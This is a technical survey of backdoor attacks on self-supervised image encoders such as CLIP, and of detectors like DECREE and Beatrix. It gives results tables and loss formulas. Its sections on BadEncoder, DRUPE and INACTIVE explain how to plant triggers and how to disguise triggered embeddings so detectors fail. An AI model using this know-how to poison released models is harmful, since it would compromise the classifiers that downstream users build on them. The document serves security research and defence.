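The target class doesn't have to appear in the encoder's training data. The attack on the traffic-sign classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, even though the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no traffic signs.

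Class imbalance, which Jia and colleagues give as the reason for the high baselines on SVHN, explains only part of them. The target class, the digit one, makes up about a fifth of SVHN's test images, but clean classifiers label 37.5% or 46.1% of triggered images as ones. They therefore also overpredict that class when the white square is present.

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within a point of the clean encoder's in most cases, including on tasks the attacker was not targeting. SVHN was again the exception, where accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning happened to produce better features for SVHN's cluttered images. If so, L₂ preserves the encoder's behaviour on images like those in the shadow dataset but allows it to change on very different ones.

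The success rates in the table depend on a good reference image. Jia and colleagues used photographs that the backdoored classifier labeled correctly, and some other truck photographs worked badly as the only reference image.

### What happens without each loss

Jia and colleagues removed one loss at a time, using the CIFAR-10 encoder and the STL-10 classifier. Clean accuracy was 76.1% and the baseline was 10.4%.

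| Loss removed | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| L₀ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| L₁ (the reference keeps its old embedding) | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| L₂ (clean images keep their old embeddings) | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Without L₀, nothing links the trigger to the reference image, and the success rate is about the baseline. Without L₁, the attack still works more than half the time. L₂ probably partly compensates for removing L₁, because CIFAR-10 contains trucks, and keeping their embeddings close to the originals limits how far the embedding of a truck photograph can move.

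Removing L₂, the loss that preserves the encoder's usefulness, lowers accuracy by 26 points, as expected, but it also ruins the attack. Jia and colleagues explain that the less accurate classifier misclassifies the reference image, so triggered images can have nearly the same features as the reference image and still not get the target label.

The attacker can't weight L₂ too heavily either. The success rate began to drop once λ₂ exceeded about 1, but it was stable for λ₁ as high as 10.

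Most other settings had little effect on the success rate. It was 99.8% with half as many passes over the shadow data, and 100% with a patch of random pixels instead of the white square. The trigger needs a minimum size, which depends on the encoder and the task. For the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack needed a square of about 3×3 pixels on SVHN, 5×5 on STL-10 and 10×10 on GTSRB. For the STL-10 encoder, 3×3 was enough on GTSRB.

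### Shadow images from another source

An attacker who republishes someone else's encoder may not have its training data. Jia and colleagues therefore compared three shadow datasets of 10,000 images each for the CIFAR-10 encoder. The first came from the encoder's training images, the second from CIFAR-10's test images, which were not used to train it, and the third from Food101, a collection of food photographs.

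| Downstream task | Encoder's training images | Other CIFAR-10 images | Food photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.2% | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 98.3% | 98.1% | 84.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

Unseen images from the same dataset work almost as well as the training images. Using food photographs instead lowers the attack's success rate by up to 13 points. The largest drop is on SVHN, where the success rate is still 47 points above the baseline. Accuracy on ordinary images barely depends on the shadow dataset. Jia and colleagues found that the attack became reliable once the shadow dataset was around 20% of the size of the encoder's training set, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

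### Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues also attacked two released encoders, a SimCLR encoder that Google trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. For Google's encoder, the shadow dataset was a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, about 13,000. CLIP's training data, 400 million captioned images, was not available, so they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 50×50 white square, and the attacker again had one reference image.

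| Encoder | Downstream task | Baseline | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ImageNet | GTSRB | 5.5% | 98.9% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| Google, ImageNet | STL-10 | 10.2% | 99.99% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Google, ImageNet | SVHN | 32.3% | 99.9% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| CLIP | GTSRB | 5.4% | 99.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| CLIP | STL-10 | 10.0% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
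| CLIP | SVHN | 20.8% | 99.99% | 70.6% | 70.3% |

Jia and colleagues trained the classifiers in these results on labelled images, but the attack also worked on CLIP classifiers built from class names alone. Editing CLIP required a much lower learning rate, 10⁻⁶ compared with 10⁻³ for the small encoders. At that rate, the attacker could plant the backdoor using a shadow dataset about 8,000 times smaller than CLIP's training data and of much lower resolution.

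### The earlier latent backdoor attack

Attacks that hide a backdoor in a model other people will build on predate BadEncoder. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the latent backdoor, an attack on classifiers that users adapt to a new task. The user copies a published "teacher" model, replaces its last layer, and trains the resulting "student" on new data, often with the early layers frozen.

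The attacker first retrains the teacher on labelled images of the target class and of other classes from a similar task. For an attack on an iris scanner, these would be iris pictures of the target person and of other people. The attacker then computes a trigger pattern that makes any image look like the target class at a chosen inner layer, and adjusts the weights to strengthen the effect. Finally, the attacker restores the teacher's original last layer, which removes the target class from its outputs, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to freeze. The backdoor becomes active when a user trains a student model whose classes include the target class.

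The adjustment step closely resembles BadEncoder. One loss pulls the features of triggered images towards the recorded features of the target class, as L₀ and L₁ together do in BadEncoder. The other is an ordinary classification loss, which keeps the model accurate and requires labels. BadEncoder replaces the classification loss with L₂, which uses the clean encoder's embeddings instead of labels, so its shadow dataset can consist of unlabelled images of any subject, including food.

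Yao and colleagues reported success rates of 96.6% to 100% on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using 3 to 50 images of the target class. With a single image, average success rates ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. The attack did far worse when Jia and colleagues adapted it to encoders, even with labelled images from the downstream task.

| Downstream task | Latent backdoor, 10% of non-target test images | Latent backdoor, 50% of non-target test images | BadEncoder |
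|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 7.1% | 12.6% | 98.7–98.8% |
| SVHN | 0.2% | 24.2% | 99.1–99.2% |
| STL-10 | 9.6% | 12.8% | 99.4–99.6% |

Both attacks used the same single image of the target class. This fairly tests what an attacker can do with one image, but it is the weakest setting for the latent backdoor, whose best original results used up to 50 images. Even with one image, its original success rates were far higher than those in the table. The table is therefore better evidence about the adapted version than about what the attack can do with the labelled data it was designed for.

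The latent backdoor also depends on users freezing the layers that carry it. Jin and colleagues note that its success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when users fine-tuned every layer. Their attack, Poison-then-Hide, targets users who fine-tune every layer, but like the latent backdoor, it needs labelled data.

### Training from scratch with one target image

BadEncoder's success depends heavily on the choice of reference image. *ESTAS* (Xue and Lou, 2022) tested the attack on ImageNet-100 with "tabby cat" as the target class, making ten attempts, each with a different photograph of a tabby as the single reference image. Two attempts had success rates above 75%, one reached 46%, and the other seven were below 4%. In most of the failed attempts, the triggered images were assigned to a similar class, such as "alley cat" or "house cat".

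According to Xue and Lou, the clean encoder already places these classes close together, so a trigger tied to one tabby photograph easily ends up in a neighbouring class. They tested only one target class, with unusually close neighbours, and ran the test to promote a competing attack. Their result is still consistent with BadEncoder's requirement that the classifier recognise the reference image. An attacker who targets one of several similar classes should expect much less than the 95% to 99.7% that Jia and colleagues report, at least with a single, untested reference image.

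ESTAS trains a new encoder from scratch instead of editing a finished one. It makes three views of every training image. Two go through ordinary self-supervised training. The third carries the trigger, and ESTAS trains the encoder to match it to a view of a single target image. The attacker pastes the trigger on after cropping and recolouring, so that it looks the same in training as at test time. On ImageNet-100, this raised the success rate from 91.2% to 98.5%.

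Fine-tuning matches the reference image at both the encoder's output and the projection head's output. Across five target classes on CIFAR-10, matching only at the head's output gave an average attack success rate of 70.0%. Matching only at the encoder's output averaged 67.2%, with individual classes ranging from 4.9% to 98.8%. Matching at both averaged 99.9%.

ESTAS succeeded on more than 92% of triggered images with each of the ten tabby photographs. Its average success rate over ten target classes was 98.5% with BYOL and 90.7% with MoCo v2. Xue and Lou compare these figures with those of SSL-Backdoor, whose attacker can only alter data. The direct matching of Chen, Gui and colleagues is a closer comparison because its attacker also controls the training. It did as well as ESTAS with BYOL and better with MoCo v2. ESTAS needs only one target image, but its attacker must carry out a full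 training run, so it suits an organisation that trains its own encoders better than someone who republishes CLIP.

### Replacing the visible patch

BadEncoder's white square is easy to see, and it is the same in every triggered image, which helps defenders reconstruct it. Later attacks keep the matching losses but change the trigger.

*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a technique from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. A neural network encodes a short text in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. Fine-tuning then links images with hidden text to the reference image. The paper reports an attack success rate of 96.57% for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10.

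In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that several other invisible triggers that work well on ordinary classifiers, including slight warping and photo filters, had much lower success rates when used in BadEncoder. They attribute this to the triggers' resemblance to the random alterations used in self-supervised training. An encoder that has learned to give an image and its recoloured version the same embedding will also ignore a trigger that recolours images. They prove that no backdoor is possible if the trigger is one of the training alterations and the encoder ignores those alterations perfectly. Real encoders don't ignore them perfectly, and fine-tuning can undo part of what they have learned, so the theorem explains why such triggers are hard to plant but doesn't rule them out.

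The INACTIVE attack trains a trigger generator with an extra loss that makes triggered images differ from randomly altered ones in hue, saturation and brightness. Other losses keep the change too small to notice. Its average success rate was 99.09%. The attacker needs to know which alterations the encoder's developers used, but this is usually public for published encoders.

The two papers disagree about hidden text as a trigger. ISSBA, one of the triggers that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found less effective, hides text in each image much as GhostEncoder does.

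A later comparison supports the sceptical view of GhostEncoder, though it comes from a paper on a competing attack. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack success rate of 80.2% for GhostEncoder in the same setting, from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, and between 35% and 79% in eight others. Slight warping reached only 4% to 16%, which fits the explanation by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. IMPERATIVE, which appears to be an earlier version of INACTIVE, reached 71% to 87%.

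DSBA trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each image and changes each pixel by at most about 8 levels out of 255. The attacker first trains the generator against a fixed encoder, then updates the encoder on every pass over the data and the generator on every third pass. The attacker trains the encoder to match a combination of several reference embeddings instead of one, which should make the attack depend less on the choice of a single reference image. Training takes twice as long as BadEncoder, roughly ten hours on one A100 GPU. The success rate was between 93.1% and 99.7% across nine combinations of datasets, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than three percentage points.

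BadEncoder's plain white square already achieved similar rates in 2021, so the contribution of these attacks is concealment. DSBA also has a loss that mixes the embeddings of triggered images in with those of clean ones. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the 2024 attack DRUPE already had the same aim, because BadEncoder's triggered images form a tight cluster that a defender can look for.

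## How triggered embeddings are detected and how attacks hide them

BadEncoder pulls the embeddings of all triggered images towards that of the same reference image. Its losses do nothing to stop these embeddings from clustering together or lying apart from those of ordinary images, so the backdoor leaves both traces. The detectors DECREE and Beatrix look for these traces, and newer attacks try to remove them.

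### The traces of a BadEncoder backdoor

Triggered images have almost identical embeddings, even when they show things as different as a ship and a frog. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of pairs of triggered images and 0.27 between those of clean pairs.

A trigger makes the embeddings of different images much more similar only in a backdoored encoder. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues added the same trigger to 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. The average similarity between their embeddings rose from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one. The difference is smaller in CLIP, where the embeddings of clean images are already more similar. After a BadEncoder attack on CLIP, Tao and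 colleagues measured similarities of 0.72 for clean images and 0.89 for triggered ones.

Triggered embeddings also lie far from clean ones. Tao and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each point in one set with a point in the other so that the pairs are as close together as possible overall, then summarises the remaining gaps. Suppose embeddings were single numbers and four clean images had the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four more clean images at 0.2, 0.9, 2.1 and 3.2 would be at a distance of about 0.16 (the square root of the average squared gap). Four triggered images, all at 6, would be at a distance of about 4.6.

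The distance between clean and triggered images was 0.1073, more than 14 times the distance of 0.0075 between two random subsets of clean images, which differ only by chance.

Part of the distance between triggered and clean embeddings comes from a difference in length. A few of the 512 numbers in a triggered embedding were above 1.0, while almost all the numbers in clean embeddings were below it. BadEncoder's losses use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so they don't stop individual numbers from growing. When Tao and colleagues forced triggered embeddings to have about the same length as clean ones, the relative distance (the distance divided by the spread of the clean embeddings) fell from 12.95 to 5.43. Since some distance remained, the directions must differ as well.

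An attacker could move triggered embeddings into the middle of the clean ones but leave them tightly clustered, or scatter them widely but leave them outside the clean ones.

### DECREE: searching for a small pattern that makes images alike

Feng and colleagues presented DECREE at CVPR 2023 as the first backdoor detector for encoders that needs neither labels nor a downstream classifier. Earlier scanners such as Neural Cleanse work on classifiers. For each class, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images to that class, and they flag the classifier if one class needs an unusually small pattern.

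A scanner that inspects classifiers, such as Neural Cleanse, helps with an encoder only if the defender builds a classifier for the task that the attacker chose. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder, using an SVHN image of the digit one as the reference image. Neural Cleanse gave the SVHN classifier built on this encoder a score of 2.18, above its alarm level of 2, but gave the STL-10 and GTSRB classifiers built on the same encoder scores of 1.23 and 1.49.

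DECREE replaces the search for a class with a search for similarity.

1. The defender takes a set of ordinary images, 1,000 in the main experiments, and starts with a random pattern *t* and a mask *m*. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the image) and 1 (show the pattern).
2. The defender blends the pattern into a batch of images and computes their embeddings.
3. The defender adjusts the mask and the pattern to make the mask as small as possible while the average similarity between the embeddings stays above 0.99.
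4. The defender divides the size of the final mask by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

In symbols, with *E* for the encoder and N for the number of images in a batch, the search is

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99, \qquad x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. Feng and colleagues print the blending formula with *m* and 1 − *m* swapped, which would make a smaller *m* produce a larger pattern and so contradict their stated aim.

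One detection method searches for a small pattern that gives different images similar embeddings when added to them. Such a pattern exists for a backdoored encoder because the attack makes the embeddings of triggered images cluster tightly. A clean encoder has no such cluster, so a pattern must cover much of the picture to have the same effect.

In one example from Tao and colleagues, the recovered mask had a size of 13.55 on an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder and 168.82 on a clean encoder. If the sum counts each of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image once, these are about 1% and 16% of the image. The pattern recovered from the backdoored encoder was also much smaller than the 100-pixel square that BadEncoder normally plants. Feng and colleagues also recovered triggers smaller than the planted ones, and suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger.

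Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders.

| Encoders | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with a target image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, with target captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |

The three missed encoders all targeted captions about the digit "one". Because several captions name the same class, triggered images cluster less tightly around a single point than they do when the target is one image.

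DECREE takes 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. The defender doesn't need the encoder's training images; for example, STL-10 images worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10. In a smaller test, 50 images gave nearly the same result as 1,000.

In the examples that Feng and colleagues show, the recovered pattern takes up 4% to 5% of the maximum for backdoored encoders and 11% to 19% for clean ones. The clean encoders come closer to the detection threshold than the backdoored ones do, and two of them, at 11.1% and 11.8%, narrowly avoid being wrongly flagged.

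The test set also favours the detector because, for attacks with a target image, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoored encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%. They describe an attacker who adds samples to the training data, but they planted these image-target backdoors with BadEncoder's code, which fine-tunes an already trained encoder. The 330 detections are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works against poisoning without captions.

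In a small separate check on three poisoning attacks, DECREE caught CorruptEncoder, recovering a pattern about 8% of the maximum size. It missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, whose recovered patterns were both about 23%. The SSL-Backdoor encoder's backdoor was weak, with an attack success rate below 10%. CTRL spreads its trigger over the whole image, while DECREE searches for a small patch.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a penalty for similarity between triggered images. Feng and colleagues tried four weights for this penalty on a CIFAR-10 encoder, with a truck from STL-10 as the target.

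| Weight of the penalty | Attack success rate | Recovered pattern, share of maximum | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 5.6% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 8.4% | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 14.0% | No |
| 2 | 31.0% | 27.6% | No |

The penalty conflicts with the attack's main goal, since images that all resemble one reference image must also resemble one another. Feng and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate. Their conclusion holds for an attack with one target point.

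### Beatrix: looking for unusual combinations of features

DECREE inspects an encoder before anyone uses it, while Beatrix inspects the images a model receives as it runs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (*The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, 2022) designed Beatrix for ordinary classifiers and for triggers that differ from image to image, which a search for one fixed pattern misses.

Beatrix records which features occur together. A layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to some feature at every position in the picture. If *v* is the table of responses, with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

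$$G = vv^\top$$

The entry for two channels is the sum of the products of their responses at each position. If the channels respond with (1, 0) and (0, 1) at two positions, their entry is 0. If both respond with (1, 0), their entry is 1, although each channel's average response is still 0.5. A method that uses only averages would miss this change.

Beatrix also computes higher-order versions by raising the responses to a power *p* before multiplying and taking the *p*-th root afterwards, which gives strong responses more weight. Ma and colleagues found that powers up to four were enough.

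The defender collects about 30 clean images per class and computes each entry's median and median absolute deviation, a measure of typical distance from the median that a few odd images hardly affect. The normal range for an entry is its median plus or minus ten of these deviations. An entry inside the range scores 0, and an entry outside it scores its distance from the nearest limit divided by that limit. With a median of 2 and a deviation of 0.1, the range runs from 1 to 3, and a value of 6 scores (6 − 3)/3 = 1.

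An image's deviation is the average score over all entries. The defender sets the alarm threshold using clean images, for instance so that 95% of them fall below it. In tests on classifiers, Ma and colleagues reported an F1 score of 91.1% for triggers that vary between images, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

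Tao and colleagues adapted Beatrix to encoders by applying it to embeddings. For a CIFAR-10 encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, it flagged 987 of 1,000 triggered images and 48 of 1,000 clean ones. For an STL-10 encoder, the counts were 992 and 48. Beatrix detects triggered images partly because their embeddings contain unusually large values, which make the products it computes unusually large.

False alarms matter more in use than in this balanced test. If 100 of 100,000 incoming images carried the trigger, these rates would give about 99 correct alarms and 4,800 false ones. Ma and colleagues reduce false alarms with a second test, which checks whether the images assigned to one class seem to come from two groups. That test needs a classifier's predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to an encoder alone.

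### DRUPE: moving triggered images in among the clean ones

Tao and colleagues designed DRUPE (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) to remove both traces. DRUPE assumes the same attacker as BadEncoder, someone who fine-tunes a clean encoder and publishes the result. The attacker has 10,000 unlabelled shadow images and three reference images, and knows nothing about the victim's classifier or its training data. The trigger is still a visible patch.

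DRUPE measures how far the triggered images lie from the clean ones with the sliced-Wasserstein distance. Finding the best pairing in 512 dimensions is hard, but on a line it is easy, because one only has to sort both sets of points and pair them in order. The attack therefore projects the embeddings onto S random directions and combines the distances along them:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\int_0^1 \big|F_c^s(z)-F_b^s(z)\big|^2\,dz\right)^{1/2}$$

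Here F_c^s(z) is the value below which a fraction *z* of the clean points fall when projected onto direction *s*, and F_b^s(z) is the corresponding value for the triggered points.

Fine-tuning the encoder to reduce *d* directly can squeeze all embeddings together, including clean ones. Triggered images then remain outliers relative to the more tightly clustered clean embeddings, and the encoder becomes less useful.

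DRUPE therefore also tracks the spread of the clean embeddings. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each known point and adds the curves up to get a smooth estimate of the whole distribution:

$$\hat{p}(e) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\left(\frac{e-e_i}{h}\right)$$

K is the bell curve, *h* is its width, and e₁ to eₙ are the clean embeddings. The variance σ² of this estimate measures how spread out the clean embeddings are. It equals the variance of the embeddings themselves plus h², so the density estimate adds little to a direct calculation. The attack then minimises d/σ. If every embedding shrinks by half, *d* and σ both fall by about half and the ratio barely changes. The attack therefore gains almost nothing by shrinking the clean embeddings, though their spread can still change.

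To undo the concentration, DRUPE gives the triggered images many places to go.

1. It makes 50 altered copies of each reference image by cropping and recolouring, which approximates the region that the target class occupies.
2. It keeps the embeddings of these copies close to those from the clean encoder, as BadEncoder does for its reference image.
3. It pushes apart copies that come from different reference images.
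4. It pulls each triggered image towards the nearest copy, so that the encoder has to change as little as possible.
5. It also pushes the triggered images away from one another.

The whole objective is

$$L = \lambda\,\frac{d}{\sigma} + \big(-L_{approx} + L_{ref} + \alpha L_{poi}\big) - L_{asr} - L_{func}$$

L_approx, L_ref, L_asr and L_poi are the average similarities in steps 2 to 5, in that order. L_func, which BadEncoder also maximises, is the similarity between the old and new embeddings of clean shadow images. The attack adjusts the weights λ and α during training.

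The table gives averages over nine pairs of encoder training set and downstream task. WB is an older attack on classifiers that directly reduces the Wasserstein distance, and Tao and colleagues adapted it to encoders. Classifiers on clean encoders averaged 76.2% accuracy. The higher averages for backdoored encoders come mostly from SVHN, where accuracy rises after this kind of fine-tuning.

| | BadEncoder | WB | DRUPE |
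|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 81.3% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Average similarity of clean images | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Average similarity of triggered images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Relative distance between clean and triggered images | 12.27 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

DRUPE is nearly as effective as BadEncoder, at least when users keep the encoder frozen. When Tao and colleagues trained the whole network on the downstream data, DRUPE's success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.6%.

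The success rate also depends on the reference images. It averaged 96.3% over five random draws of three images, but was 68.2% with three atypical ones. It fell from 97.2% to 84.6% when the shadow data was 5% of the encoder's training images instead of 20%.

### Whether detectors catch DRUPE

Tao and colleagues ran both detectors on encoders from several attacks. The Beatrix tests used CIFAR-10 encoders, except for the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis, which used ImageNet. Tao and colleagues also adapted AdvEmbed from classifiers. This attack trains an extra network to tell triggered embeddings from clean ones, then trains the backdoor to fool that network.

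| Attack | Triggered images flagged by Beatrix | Backdoored encoders flagged by DECREE |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 987 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 856 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| WB | 121 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| AdvEmbed | 0 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
| DRUPE | 80 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 |

Beatrix flagged 47 to 57 of 1,000 clean images in each test, so its 80 detections for DRUPE are little better than chance. WB and AdvEmbed evade Beatrix, but their triggered images still form a tight cluster, which DECREE finds.

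A variant of DECREE that also requires the embeddings of triggered images to lie outside the cluster of clean embeddings did no better against DRUPE, flagging none of ten encoders. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor, even with a classifier for the right task, though its anomaly score of 1.84 was close to the detection threshold of 2.

The DECREE tests used only ten backdoored encoders per attack. The symposium's reviewers pointed out that most experiments relied on SimCLR and ResNet networks, which were already dated. Tao and colleagues ran one test on a vision transformer trained with Mugs, a newer method. DRUPE's success rate was lower in that test, at 84.0%, and both detectors failed again.

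In principle, a defender who knows how DRUPE works has a better chance of detecting it. DRUPE matches each triggered image to its nearest reference, so images that share a reference may still have very similar embeddings. But Tao and colleagues calculate that, with three references, the probability that 15 images picked at random for the trigger search all share a reference is about (1/3)^14, or two in ten million.

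That calculation assumes a defender who picks images blindly. Tao and colleagues also tested defenders who try to find the groups:

- One defender sorted clean images into three clusters by their embeddings and ran DECREE on each cluster. This classified 60% of ten clean and ten backdoored encoders correctly, where guessing would give 50%.
- Another defender compared how well clean images cluster in clean and backdoored encoders. The average scores were 0.108 and 0.112, too close to be useful.
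- A third defender searched for a pattern that reduces the straight-line distance between embeddings instead of the angle. This did no better than guessing.

In a further test, the defender's images included a group known to share a reference. When that group made up 60% of the images, DECREE flagged two of ten backdoored encoders, and at 80% it flagged nine. DRUPE therefore still leaves tight clusters, but a search over all images at once misses them.

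DRUPE's average similarity of 0.34 on the traffic-sign task with three references is consistent with this. If the embeddings of the triggered images formed three equal groups, identical within each group and at right angles between groups, a third of all pairs would have similarity 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.33. With two references, the same calculation gives 0.50, and Tao and colleagues measured 0.49. It fails for five and ten references, where it gives 0.20 and 0.10 but the measured value was 0.35 for both.

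All three informed defenders kept the groups fixed while searching for a pattern. Searching for one pattern that produces a few tight clusters would test DRUPE's weakness more directly.

### Hiding the trigger in the picture

DRUPE disguises triggered embeddings but still uses a visible patch as the trigger. GhostEncoder and INACTIVE hide the trigger in the image, but both assume the attacker controls the encoder's fine-tuning, so they don't show what an attacker could do by poisoning data alone.

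In the basic version of the steganography behind GhostEncoder, one network hides a message in an image and another recovers it. Training balances visible changes to the image against errors in the recovered message. The resulting noise differs from image to image, so DECREE has no single pattern to reconstruct. But the attack uses a reference image, so the triggered embeddings are probably still concentrated.

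Wang, Yin and colleagues also used GhostEncoder to test a defence that checks images at inference time. STRIP, a method for classifiers, blends a suspicious image with many clean ones. If the predictions hardly vary, a trigger is probably dominating them. STRIP failed on BadEncoder because clean images also gave steady predictions when the classifier used a self-supervised encoder. A modified version, STRIP-Cl, counts how often the most common class appears among the blends. It separated triggered from clean images for BadEncoder and for a strengthened SSL-Backdoor, but GhostEncoder evaded it, probably because blending damages faint noise much more than a solid patch.

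Most invisible triggers fail in an encoder because, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, they resemble the random alterations used in training. If a ship image has the same embedding with and without the trigger, an attacker who moves the triggered image's embedding towards that of a truck also moves the plain image's embedding, and the encoder stops working on ordinary images.

They tested several such triggers with BadEncoder's fine-tuning on the six combinations of CIFAR-10 or STL-10 as training data and a different downstream task.

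| Trigger | Average success rate | Range over the six combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 10.9% | 5.2–18.0% |
| CTRL's colour pattern | 29.3% | 3.3–98.0% |
| Kelvin photo filter | 25.9% | 1.2–73.0% |
| Xpro2 photo filter | 21.5% | 5.9–42.4% |
| INACTIVE | 99.1% | 98.0–99.8% |

Other researchers got similar results for warping and hidden text. Using BadEncoder's fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues measured success rates of 10.2% for warping and 10.0% for ISSBA, the trigger that resembles GhostEncoder's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 11.0% for ISSBA on Google's ImageNet encoder. These rates are at chance level and far below the rate reported for GhostEncoder.

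A trigger's resemblance to the training alterations cannot fully explain the ranges in the table. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, CTRL's pattern succeeded on 98.0% of traffic-sign images but only 16.9% of STL-10 images. The trigger and the training alterations were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the downstream task or the reference image.

INACTIVE makes its triggers unlike the augmentations used in training and also limits the Wasserstein distance between the features of triggered and clean images. The attacker alternates between updating the trigger generator and the encoder.

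DECREE flagged none of the six INACTIVE encoders. The patterns it recovered were 15% to 39% of the maximum size, at least as large as those from clean encoders, so a higher threshold would not help. For INACTIVE, Beatrix flagged none of 500 triggered images with a CIFAR-10 encoder and 5 of 500 with an STL-10 encoder. For BadEncoder, it flagged 499 and 458.

Beatrix's failure suggests that the Wasserstein term removed the outliers. DECREE's failure is less informative, because a search for one small patch can miss a faint trigger that covers the whole image, even if the triggered embeddings are tightly clustered. INACTIVE has no loss that spreads the triggered embeddings out. Later detectors don't search for a patch. For example, *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) compares an image with a picture decoded from its embedding.

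## How classifiers trained on a backdoored encoder inherit the trigger

Triggered embeddings do no harm until someone trains a classifier on the encoder, whether they form a tight cluster, as in BadEncoder, or are mixed in with clean ones, as in DRUPE. The backdoor remains even if that person collected every image and checked every label. The labels determine how the classifier maps embeddings to classes, but the attacker has already changed the embeddings that the encoder produces for triggered images.

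### Why clean labels do not help

A user who freezes the encoder f′ and trains a linear probe gives class k the score w_k · f′(x) + b_k. With the usual classification loss, one training step changes the weights of class k by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta \sum_i \big(y_{ik}-p_{ik}\big)\, f'(x_i)$$

Here η is the step size, p_ik is the probe's current probability of class k for image i, and y_ik is 1 if image i has label k and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the user's labelled images, so each step only adds or subtracts their embeddings. If none of these images contains the trigger, no step corrects the score of a triggered image.

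An attacker who fine-tunes an encoder to plant a backdoor keeps the embeddings of ordinary images almost unchanged, so a classifier trained on those embeddings ends up with nearly the same weights as one trained on a clean encoder.

A small example shows how the probe classifies triggered images. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the probe has weights (1, 0) for the target class, (0, 1) for another class, and no offsets. The first number is then the embedding's score for the target class, and the second is its score for the other class. Suppose also that the attack has worked perfectly, so every triggered image has the same embedding as the reference image.

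- If the reference image is at (0.8, 0.6), the target class wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The probe assigns the reference image and every triggered image to the target class, and the attack success rate is 100%.
- If the reference image is at (0.6, 0.8), the other class wins. The probe assigns every triggered image to that class, and the attack success rate is 0%.

In both encoders, the triggered images' embeddings match the reference image's, and the reference image and ordinary images keep their original embeddings. The three BadEncoder losses therefore reach their minimum total of −3 for both, but they don't measure whether the reference image was on the right side of the classifier's boundary to begin with.

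Real embeddings match only approximately, so the reference image's lead over the other classes matters too. Let r be its embedding, t the embedding of a triggered image, w_T the weights of the target class, and m_k the lead of the target class over class k at r. The probe is certain to assign t to the target class if, for every other class k,

$$\lVert t-r\rVert < \frac{m_k}{\lVert w_T-w_k\rVert}$$

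At (0.8, 0.6) the lead is 0.2 and the denominator is about 1.41, so a triggered embedding may be up to 0.14 away. The reference image is about 8 degrees from the boundary. A cosine similarity of 0.99 to the reference image just about guarantees success, but an embedding with a similarity of 0.95 is about 18 degrees away and can fall on the wrong side of the boundary. A reference image at (1, 0) is 45 degrees from the boundary, so any similarity above 0.71 is enough. An attacker with a typical picture of the target class can therefore succeed with much looser matching.

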